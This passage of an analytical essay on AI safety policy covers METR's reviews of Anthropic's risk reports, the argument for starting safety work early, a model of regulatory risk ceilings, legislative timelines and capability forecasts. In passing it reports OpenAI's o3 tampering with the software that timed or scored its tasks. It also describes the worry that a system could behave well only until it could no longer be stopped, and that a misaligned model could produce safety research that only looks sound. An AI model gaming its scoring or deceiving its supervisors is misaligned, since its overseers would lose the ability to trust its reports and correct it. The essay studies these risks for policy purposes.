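METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has since examined part of what Cotra described, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development. METR received extensive private data and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the deleted information "could accelerate other AI developers".

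This is selective disclosure, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in it, but its reason may still be good. If publication helps rivals build stronger models sooner, it leaves less time to prepare for those models. Similarly, a full account of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found might help attackers.

A developer could avoid much of this by giving the full evidence only to the government. Casper and colleagues allow for that, with redacted documents for the public and complete ones for the authorities. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes what would be lost if the evidence stayed secret. Competitors learn about one another's safety methods mainly from public documents, because sharing them privately is legally and socially difficult. Outside scientists have different incentives from company staff, who stand to gain more from moving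 fast. Publication also lets readers judge whether an evaluator did a good job or was too friendly to the company that gave it access.

Cotra, who now works on METR's investigations, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify, and that investigators should focus on producing new evidence before they talk of auditing safety claims. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part in the pilot. METR stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Voluntary access can therefore produce useful evidence, but the companies remain free to refuse the next request.

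### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much an outside reviewer can learn when a developer does cooperate. Anthropic argued in its first risk report, in February 2026, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in May but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but it was persuaded by its own tests and by the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

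The second report followed in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic also disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its automated filters against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several ways its assessment of misalignment could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or they might change suddenly as they grow larger.

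Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) responded for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, which aims to give models the intended goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

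The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during Anthropic's review. An evaluator can evidently publish serious criticism under such terms, although readers would probably not learn of a review that a company had blocked.

People who favour waiting can cite the agreement that current risk was low. But an assurance based on models' limited capabilities stops holding as models improve, and the review found no comparably strong assurance to replace it. A government that waited for Anthropic's tests to show danger before regulating would be relying on methods that METR doubted could detect it.

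The same problem appeared in November, when METR reviewed another part of the August report with much greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found that they had plausibly already crossed the threshold meant to give early warning of it. Even with access to private data, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain about how to interpret much of the evidence. A legislature that tied new duties to such a threshold would also have to say who decides whether a model has reached it when the evidence is this uncertain.

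## The argument that safety work must start early

METR's doubts about Anthropic's tests are relevant to when safety work should start. If governments need better tests to recognise a danger, somebody has to develop them before the danger arrives. People who want work to begin now think much other AI safety work must also be done in advance.

### The lead-time inequality

Let *W* be the date on which evidence of a danger prompts action, *L* the lead time of the work that would prevent the harm, and *H* the date on which the harm would otherwise happen. Work that starts at *W* is ready at *W* + *L*, so waiting is safe only if

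*W* + *L* ≤ *H*.

The warning interval, *H* − *W*, has to be at least as long as *L*. A government that demands stronger evidence acts later, which shortens the interval. People who want strong evidence before regulating therefore have more reason than others to want the slow work done in advance.

Starting early doesn't always help. Suppose a research programme takes five years and convincing evidence will appear in four. If researchers start now, they finish in year 5, and if they wait for the evidence, they finish in year 9. The early start matters only if the harm would come between years 5 and 9. If it would come sooner, even work begun today will finish too late, though partial results may still be useful. If it would come after year 9, waiting does no damage.

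The argument therefore requires some chance that the harm falls within that window, but nobody has to know the year or think a catastrophe likely. Suppose the chance is 10%, the harm would be 1,000, and the finished work would prevent 30% of it. Starting now saves 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 30 on average. If starting now costs 10 more than starting later, as it might for a research programme, it is worthwhile whenever the chance is above about 3%. If it costs 100 more, as it might for an expensive restriction, the chance would have to be above about 33%. A 10% chance would therefore justify starting the research programme now, but not the restriction.

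### Asteroids, aliens and a volcano

In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the right time to worry about a problem depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem will occur. He was responding, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about superintelligent AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell gave the example of a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069. People would start work on a solution at once rather than wait until 2068, because nobody could say in advance how long it would take.

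Russell's book *Human Compatible* has another comparison, retold by TIME, in which the date is uncertain, unlike in the asteroid example. An advanced alien civilisation emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. Being unsure of the arrival date by 20 years would be no reason to put off preparing.

Both comparisons show that lead time matters, but they start after a warning that everyone accepts, and people disagree about whether AI policy has had one. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord describes a less certain case. A mayor hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because experts also find it credible that there will be no eruption. Ord thinks many ministers will treat AI forecasts this way. He also thinks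 waiting for the uncertainty to clear won't help, because it will probably last until the events arrive, when only crude responses remain.

The volcano is still easier to forecast than AI in one respect, since volcanologists have records of past eruptions and AI forecasters have only their judgement. Ord's own forecast gives a median date of 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred, for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. In August 2026 Ord told Wiblin that his median was still 2038 but that arrival within nine months was possible.

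### Which work is better done early

The inequality treats all work as equally useful whenever people do it. In 2014, Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked how the value of work changes with its date. (An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.)

The main reason to leave safety work until later is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so later work can be better aimed. Someone might spend a decade on the safety of self-improving AI, only to learn that another risk mattered more, that the important problem lay in a different part of AI, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway.

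Other kinds of work gain from an early start. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, changing course sooner prevents more wasted effort. Training is useful for longer if it comes first. Recruiting and fundraising can multiply effort, and Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some work also has what Ord calls serial depth, meaning that each stage has to wait for the one before, as with the storeys of a skyscraper.

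The lead-time argument for research depends heavily on serial depth. If researchers could do all the stages at once, a government could wait and then hire many more of them. Extra money fails to shorten *L* much only when one result depends on another. Ord was less sure about serial depth than about any other factor, and the examples he knew from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

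Ord concluded that people should concentrate first on direction, training and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. Research on specific risks in 2014 might have been worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. In that case, someone with a year to spend on it should work early only if the chance that later work would come too late is above 90%. If early work were worth half as much as later work, the threshold would be 50%.

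Society doesn't face quite that choice, because research time left unused in 2026 can't be saved for 2032, except as money or training. The discount should also be smaller now, because Ord was writing when surveyed experts put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away and researchers had nothing like current models to study. Ord still sees room for slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by only a fifth.

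Others give more weight to scenarios in which AI arrives early. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that earlier work is preferable, all else being equal, because the date of the risk is uncertain, extra work brings diminishing returns, and more people will probably join later. It also suggests that an early arrival of AI may deserve more attention than its probability alone would justify, because there would be no later chance to prepare for it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that if AI comes later, people can first gather more resources and understand the problem better, which can make work aimed at that case more effective. It still concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most if AI arrives in two to ten years.

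### The problem Turing could not have solved

Scott Alexander's 2015 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex considers a stronger form of the worry that early researchers can't foresee later problems. A commenter had asked what would have happened if Alan Turing had tried to prevent computer hacking in 1945. Turing might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box, away from German spies. AI safety research in 2015 could turn out to be just as irrelevant.

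Alexander took the objection seriously. He was more than 95% confident that human-level AI would eventually come, that far more capable AI would follow, and that humanity's survival would then depend on its goals. But he was only about 50% confident that useful research was possible in 2015 and should start then. He answered that researchers could identify problems common to many kinds of mind, and that nobody was proposing to write the code for a future AI. Physicists had similarly discovered the speed-of-light limit long before anyone could build a ship fast enough for it to matter.

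He also gave reasons not to leave everything to later researchers with better models to study. A system might behave well only until people could no longer stop it, so its earlier behaviour would mislead anyone testing it. AI might also go from human level to far beyond it within days or months. And some problems take a long time to solve. Philosophers had worked for 345 years on Pascal's Wager, in which a tiny chance of an enormous reward outweighs everything else, without finding a general solution.

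The first of these reasons matters most for policy, because it means that the evidence gained by waiting may be misleading, not just late. But it also weakens the case for early research, because if tests on a human-level system reveal little about a superhuman one, theory developed without any system to test could easily be wrong too.

### What carried over to today's models

Some advocates of early work expected AI systems to change. Cotton-Barratt's project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety* predicts that superintelligent AI will not use the architectures that existed when the summary was written, which may favour building up the research field over solving particular problems. Alexander's essay named three lines of research, and enough time has passed to see how each has fared.

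The first was wireheading, in which a system trained to earn a reward finds a way to get the reward without doing the task. Alexander imagined an AI that was supposed to cure cancer but instead altered its own record of how much cancer it had cured. The problem also applies to current language models, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour scores highly. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had tampered with the software that timed or scored its work on some tasks. Alexander thought the problem might stay hidden until AI was superhuman, but it appeared in much weaker systems, where researchers could study real cases, which partly supports the people who would have waited.

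The second, decision theory, has carried over least to language models. Alexander worried that an AI choosing by formal calculation could fall for Pascal's Wager, letting anyone control it with an absurdly large threat. Researchers had a forum for this kind of work, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. *Timeline of AI safety* connects its launch with a shift towards technical research. Language models, however, learn from text and feedback and have no explicit formula for weighing outcomes. Developers built them without solving the Wager. Decision theory may matter for later systems, but so far it is the best example of the objection.

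The third was that it is hard to give an AI a goal without it taking the words too literally. Alexander thought researchers would have to build in the wish to do what people mean "from the ground up", and asked how anyone could make human ethics formal enough for a computer. Developers found a method that didn't require formalizing ethics. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by asking people which of two video clips they preferred. The method needed only a system that could learn and a person who could judge, so it worked on language models years later, and it is now a standard part of post-training. Current models usually understand what a user means, but they don't always respect the limits the user took for granted, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

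Early work thus did better when it described a general weakness of learning systems, or tested a method on the systems of the time, than when it assumed a particular design. Three lines of research picked in hindsight can't show how often early work succeeds, but they suggest that it is hard to tell in advance which work will be useful. That is a reason to fund several approaches cheaply.

### Research, institutions and binding limits

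Uncertainty about future dangers is less of a problem for institutions than for research, because a government body with skilled staff, secure computers and access to frontier models can turn to whichever danger appears. Ord's essay makes the same point about money, influence and other general-purpose resources. A government body of this kind also takes time to build, because its staff have to learn from earlier tests before they can design better ones.

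*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) applies the argument for starting early to risk management. Nuclear regulators can estimate the chance of damage to a reactor core because they know what they are measuring. Nobody can do that yet for an AI system that might help make a biological weapon, and reliable figures may not exist until the system does. Karnofsky thinks mature methods could take decades. A government that waited for them before regulating, or a developer that paused until they were ready, would wait far too long.

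Karnofsky instead proposes starting with rough methods and continually improving them, as technology companies do with products. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published safety frameworks that they described as preliminary. By December 2024, however, few companies had revised theirs, so the approach was slower in practice than it was meant to be. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, discloses a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

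Governments find it harder to work this way, because every change to a law means another political fight. Karnofsky therefore suggests starting with institutes that can publish findings but have little power to enforce them, and with laws that require outside audits but leave the details to companies. Legislators could later give an institute more power if it earned a good reputation, or less if it didn't.

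Binding limits on what developers may build or release need a further argument, because officials can impose such limits quickly if they already have the legal power and a reliable test, and because limits cost much more than research if the danger turns out not to be real.

The case for an early limit is strongest when a step can't be undone. If a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the last chance to prevent misuse is the day of release, even if the first attack comes a year later. *H* in the inequality must then be the release date, and the warning interval may disappear. Even so, the limit may not be worth what the public would lose.

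### A model of risk ceilings and deadlines

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models what binding limits would achieve if AI began to automate its own development. The model starts when an AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, getting from the first point to the second takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

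A developer divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models (capability research) and safety research. At full speed they get 45%, 50% and 5%. The total doubles every six months. At any moment, the monthly hazard of catastrophe is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the danger of operating the current model, *k* the danger of each further step in capability, *v* the speed of progress and *S* the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress spreads the steps out but means more months with a dangerous model. Safety knowledge reduces both kinds of danger, and it keeps doing so for every later model.

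Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both a ceiling on the monthly hazard and a delay of no more than 12 months. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research would have to halve it almost six times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months with all computing power devoted to safety, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12-month delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule could meet both limits. The lead-time inequality applies here, with research time as the lead time.

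One workable policy is for a developer to spend the first year entirely on safety and then follow its original schedule a year late. By then it has four times the computing power, so capability research needs only an eighth of that power instead of half, and safety research can have the rest. Even if safety research is only 69% as productive as assumed, this policy lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first 30 months.

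Gan also compares six rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. All the rules except the safety floor use up a year of delay.

| Rule | What the developer must do | Fall in risk, main scenario (percentage points) | Range across ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | Reserve minimum shares for customers and safety research | 59 | Fall of 15 to 71 |
| Pause with safety | Stop capability research and give its share to safety | 55 | Fall of 21 to 68 |
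| Safety floor | Move computing power from customers to safety, without slowing down | 29 | Fall of 7 to 44 |
| Pause for customers only | Stop all dedicated research and serve customers | 12 | Fall of 6 to 17 |
| Risk ceiling | Slow down when the monthly hazard reaches the cap | 11 | From a rise of 24 to a fall of 74 |
| Research-model lag | Use only older models for capability research | 7 | From a rise of 12 to a fall of 36 |

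The rules that move computing power into safety research early lower the risk most consistently. Of the two pauses, the one used for safety research achieves over four times as much as the one used only to serve customers. The ceiling and the lag cause most of their delay near the end, when the models are already dangerous. Each extra month then adds more risk, and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. Late delay does better if safety research becomes more productive as models or computing power improve, or if the danger continues after the 18 months.

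The advantage of starting early depends on safety research working. If the research produced nothing, the compute floors would raise the risk by about 5 points, because the developer would spend longer with each dangerous model. The advantage also depends on whether knowledge gained from weak models protects stronger ones, and the evidence from older lines of research is mixed. When Gan assumes that half of this knowledge is lost and that research becomes three times as productive, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves from the start to the tenth month. Even then, waiting improves the result by only about 3 points, and either assumption alone makes almost no difference.

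Other assumptions are harder to check. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the AI Futures Project's guess that a system of risk caps would cut the risk to 40%, and treats that system as equivalent to a year's pause. Many experts also put the risk far below 75%. Gan finds that a lower figure leaves the productivity requirements unchanged, but only if the ceiling falls in proportion. Doubling the 18 months to 36 reverses only one of the main comparisons, though customers then lose 43% of five years' value under the policy of learning first. Gan also assumes that developers obey the rule, that someone can measure the hazard, and that the rule doesn't affect the rival's progress. In practice, inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. The 2017 work on human preferences was arguably both, since it made models better behaved and more useful.

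"Early" in this model means the first months after AI has automated software engineering, so the results don't support slowing development before then. They imply that a regulator would need rules, inspectors and a way to classify computing power ready by that point, because three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The most valuable preparation might be to measure how much safety research reduces risk, which Gan says nobody has done. If a regulator could rule out safety research being less productive than assumed, it could keep both promises and customers would lose about 4% of five years' value instead of 13%.

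## How long safety work and AI laws take

The regulator in Gan's model has 30 months to get safety research ahead of the danger. Past projects give some idea of what researchers, legislators and diplomats can finish in that time.

### Cases with known dates

The work on human preferences took more than five years to reach the public. Christiano and colleagues published *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, their study with simulated robots, in June 2017. OpenAI tried the method on language models in 2019 and made models trained this way the default in its paid service for developers in January 2022. Ouyang and colleagues described those models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). ChatGPT brought the method to a mass audience in November 2022. Part of the delay came from waiting for language models good enough to be worth training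 this way, so more safety researchers might not have shortened it by much.

Britain set up a testing body much faster. It announced its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. A year later, the institute and its US counterpart published *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), which describes tests they ran before the model's release. The institute grew out of a government taskforce formed earlier in 2023, so the whole process took closer to a year and a half. The tests also depended on Anthropic's willingness to provide the model.

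Legislation took longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. Its duties begin in stages, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's researchers keep up to date:

- **February 2025:** the bans on prohibited practices
- **August 2025:** the duties on general-purpose models, at first without fines for their developers
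- **August 2026:** most of the other rules, along with enforcement
- **December 2026:** the bans that lawmakers added in 2026
- **December 2027:** the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants
- **August 2028:** the rules for high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate

The last two dates were originally August 2026 and August 2027, so the 2026 amendments moved them back by 16 and 12 months.

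One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards weren't ready. Under the Act, a company that follows an official "harmonised" standard is legally presumed to comply. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the law requires. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for the high-risk standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished.

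The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It refers developers to a code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption of conformity. Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mainly gave Brussels more time and left the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. If the standards for those systems are late again, companies will face the same uncertainty in December 2027.

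The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, have taken longest. States discussed the subject for 13 years before they agreed to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Under the agreement, reached in Geneva on 21 November 2026, a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. The states put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia thought existing humanitarian law covered these weapons. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting.

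| Work | Start | Usable result | Time taken | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | June 2017, first paper | November 2022, ChatGPT | 5 years 5 months | Christiano and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues |
| British AI Safety Institute | November 2023, announcement | November 2024, joint report on a test before release | 1 year | The institutes' report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
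| AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021, proposal | August 2025, duties apply | 4 years 3 months | European Parliament |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | April 2021, proposal | December 2027 to August 2028, duties apply | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months | European Parliament |
| EU standards for high-risk systems | May 2023, request | October 2026, first standard only | 3 years 5 months so far | European Parliament |
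| UN rules on autonomous weapons | 2013, first agreement to hold talks | None yet; drafting runs to 2028 | 13 years so far | The Science Diplomat; JURIST |

These times measure different things, because a law often deliberately gives companies time to prepare, while a research method is usable as soon as someone can apply it. Just over four of the seven years between the AI Act's proposal and the start of its last duties come after its publication. A legislature in a hurry could shorten that period, though this would put some burden on the companies that have to comply.

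A long process doesn't always involve a lot of work, either. The UN talks run by consensus, so any of 128 states can block a decision. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, but that wasn't enough for consensus. More diplomats would not have helped, because powerful states disagreed. Six well-known cases also can't give a typical figure for AI policy, and people who write about slow government tend to pick slow examples.

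The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, a late addition that Leicht describes, came faster. They began to apply two years and eight months after ChatGPT appeared, while the whole process took four years and three months. Legislators could respond sooner to a new kind of system because they already had a bill in progress.

### How fast capabilities are improving

METR tracks the speed of AI progress by measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person needs to finish the task. Most of the tasks are in software. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the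 figure was about an hour.

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, which is 5.9 times 27 hours, or about 2.6 doublings. If the trend held, a model would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in about nine months, around August 2027.

Transformer reports that most measures in one US draft bill would take 18 months to start. At the same rate, horizons would double five times in that period, growing by a factor of 2⁵ = 32 from 27 hours to 864. That is more than five months of full-time work. The EU postponed its first set of high-risk rules by 16 months, during which horizons would grow by a factor of about 22.

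These calculations assume that METR's measure is accurate and that the trend continues. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the first assumption. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exact, although some of these times come from a few attempts or a guess. Allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the date of a 160-hour horizon by about four months in either direction. The check also could not rule out that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which would affect the trend.

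How hard it is to double an AI model's time horizon depends on where it starts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth was therefore easier to achieve. This doesn't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

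Forecasts of the measure have done reasonably well. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a range of about 15 to 40. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast was much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is a good reason not to revise a forecast much after one result.

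### What time horizons leave out

Tasks with checkable answers are easier to train on and grade than most work. Epoch AI, a research group, has therefore tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch judges the results by the standards it applies to its staff (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

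*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of the available marks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so benchmark scores are evidently a rough guide to how useful a model is at work.

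The gap may be closing quickly, as the two leading models in October averaged 65%. But a research group can't publish work that is four-fifths right, and an average of 82% can still leave a person to do most of the work of finding the errors.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly that AI progress is slower than METR's trend implies, using data that OpenAI and Google released about their staff's use of AI. Naam compares the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time with the length the trend implies for the same models. The implied length is 33 times the length measured inside OpenAI and 41 times the length measured inside Google. The length measured inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead.

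With exponential growth at METR's doubling rate, models make up for a starting point 33 times lower in about 18 months. Slower doubling makes a bigger difference over time than a lower starting point. Cotra puts the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 at roughly seven months. The table applies these figures to METR's 27 hours, on the assumption that Naam's ratio also holds at a 50% success rate.

| Assumption | Time until a 160-hour horizon | Growth in 18 months |
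|---|---|---|
| METR's figures are right and the trend holds | 9 months | 32 times |
| Horizons are really 2.3 times shorter | 14 months | 32 times |
| Horizons double every seven months | 18 months | 6 times |
| Horizons are really 33 times shorter | 27 months | 32 times |
| Horizons are 33 times shorter and double every seven months | 4 years 5 months | 6 times |

Under the last assumption, a law that took as long as the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models would apply about two months before models could do a month's work (160 hours). A law that took as long as the Act's rules for high-risk systems would be too late even under this assumption. However, a 160-hour horizon is not dangerous in itself, and nobody knows what horizon a model would need to cause a catastrophe.

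### Forecasts for 2027 and later

The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan used, forecasts more consequential events than a time horizon, such as the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its contributors expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

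This was a large change of mind. In August even the most aggressive forecaster among them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Under Kokotajlo's model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

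Lifland and colleagues' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods start from the same information about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders can't easily narrow this range without the evidence that Anthropic removed. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would change the main conclusion.

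In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario they had published in 2025. They later raised that figure to about 75%. They calculated that at the 65% pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

OpenAI's plans suggest a slightly later date. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, a less demanding goal than replacing the whole staff. The company had aimed for an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and, by its own measurements, met that goal on time. Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI is much later, but it predates METR's estimate.

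Automating AI research may not immediately lead to AI far beyond human ability. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. One objection to continued acceleration is that more AI researchers need more computing power for their experiments. This need has not yet prevented a doubling in speed, which Davidson thinks rules out the strictest versions of the objection, but it could still slow progress later.

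If Lifland and colleagues are right, a government would have about a year, too little time to repeat most of the work in the table of past cases. It could found an institute and publish a first test, but not propose and pass a law like the AI Act. They also think that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the weights, so on their schedule better security is already overdue. If Naam is closer to right, a government has time to pass an ordinary law, provided it starts soon. Neither forecast is reliable enough for a government to plan for only one date.

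### Whether AI will shorten the lead times

All the completed cases in the table come from years when people did most of the work. AI might do safety work much faster, in which case governments and researchers could start later and still be ready. OpenAI gives this as one of its reasons for automating research, since an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment and defences.

The best evidence for this comes from formal verification, in which someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a given property and a computer checks each step. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic and the company Theorem, October 2026) describes how Claude wrote such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. People had needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small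 operating system.

The seL4 team proved that the system's core does what its specification requires, while many of Claude's proofs covered much narrower properties. For one library, Claude proved that test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Dividing 20 person-years by the time Claude needed would therefore exaggerate the speedup. Even so, much of the world's software relies on libraries like these, and few people would have paid experts to verify 123 of them by hand.

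Verification suits AI unusually well because a small, well-understood program can check a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. A person still has to decide what to prove, and for many questions about AI, nobody knows how to state the property precisely. Researchers can write down what it means for a library never to read outside its memory, but they don't know how to do the same for a model not deceiving the people who supervise it, so they have to test the model for evidence.

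AI is much less useful for designing those tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to invent new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In Epoch's test, Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by humans, which would be a serious fault in a system judging its own safety research. The doubts about Anthropic's risk reports suggest that these abilities are the scarcest.

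Experiments fall in between. OpenAI reports that its researchers write more code and run more experiments with AI's help, while people still choose the priorities and judge the results. Safety researchers should benefit in the same way. But Davidson thinks computing power could become the limit. If it does, the shortage will first affect safety teams that have only a small share of that power, such as the 5% in Gan's model.

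AI could also draft legislation, summarise thousands of public comments, or compare two versions of a standard. It probably can't do much to speed up the slowest parts of lawmaking, where people with conflicting interests have to bargain and those who lose have to accept the result. CEN and CENELEC missed both their deadlines when capable language models were cheap and widely available. The states at the UN talks have plenty of draft text, but they disagree about whether to be bound by it.

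Checking whether the results can be trusted also takes time. If an AI system reports that its successor is safe, a regulator needs some reason to believe it, and a misaligned model might produce research that only looks sound. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to give a superhuman AI researcher the right goals. If they are right, the safety work would depend on a system that nobody had yet shown to be safe.

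The steps that AI can't speed up limit how much time it can save overall. Suppose a new safety test takes 36 months, with 24 spent on coding and experiments and 12 on getting regulators and companies to agree on it. If AI makes the technical part ten times faster, the whole process still takes 14.4 months.

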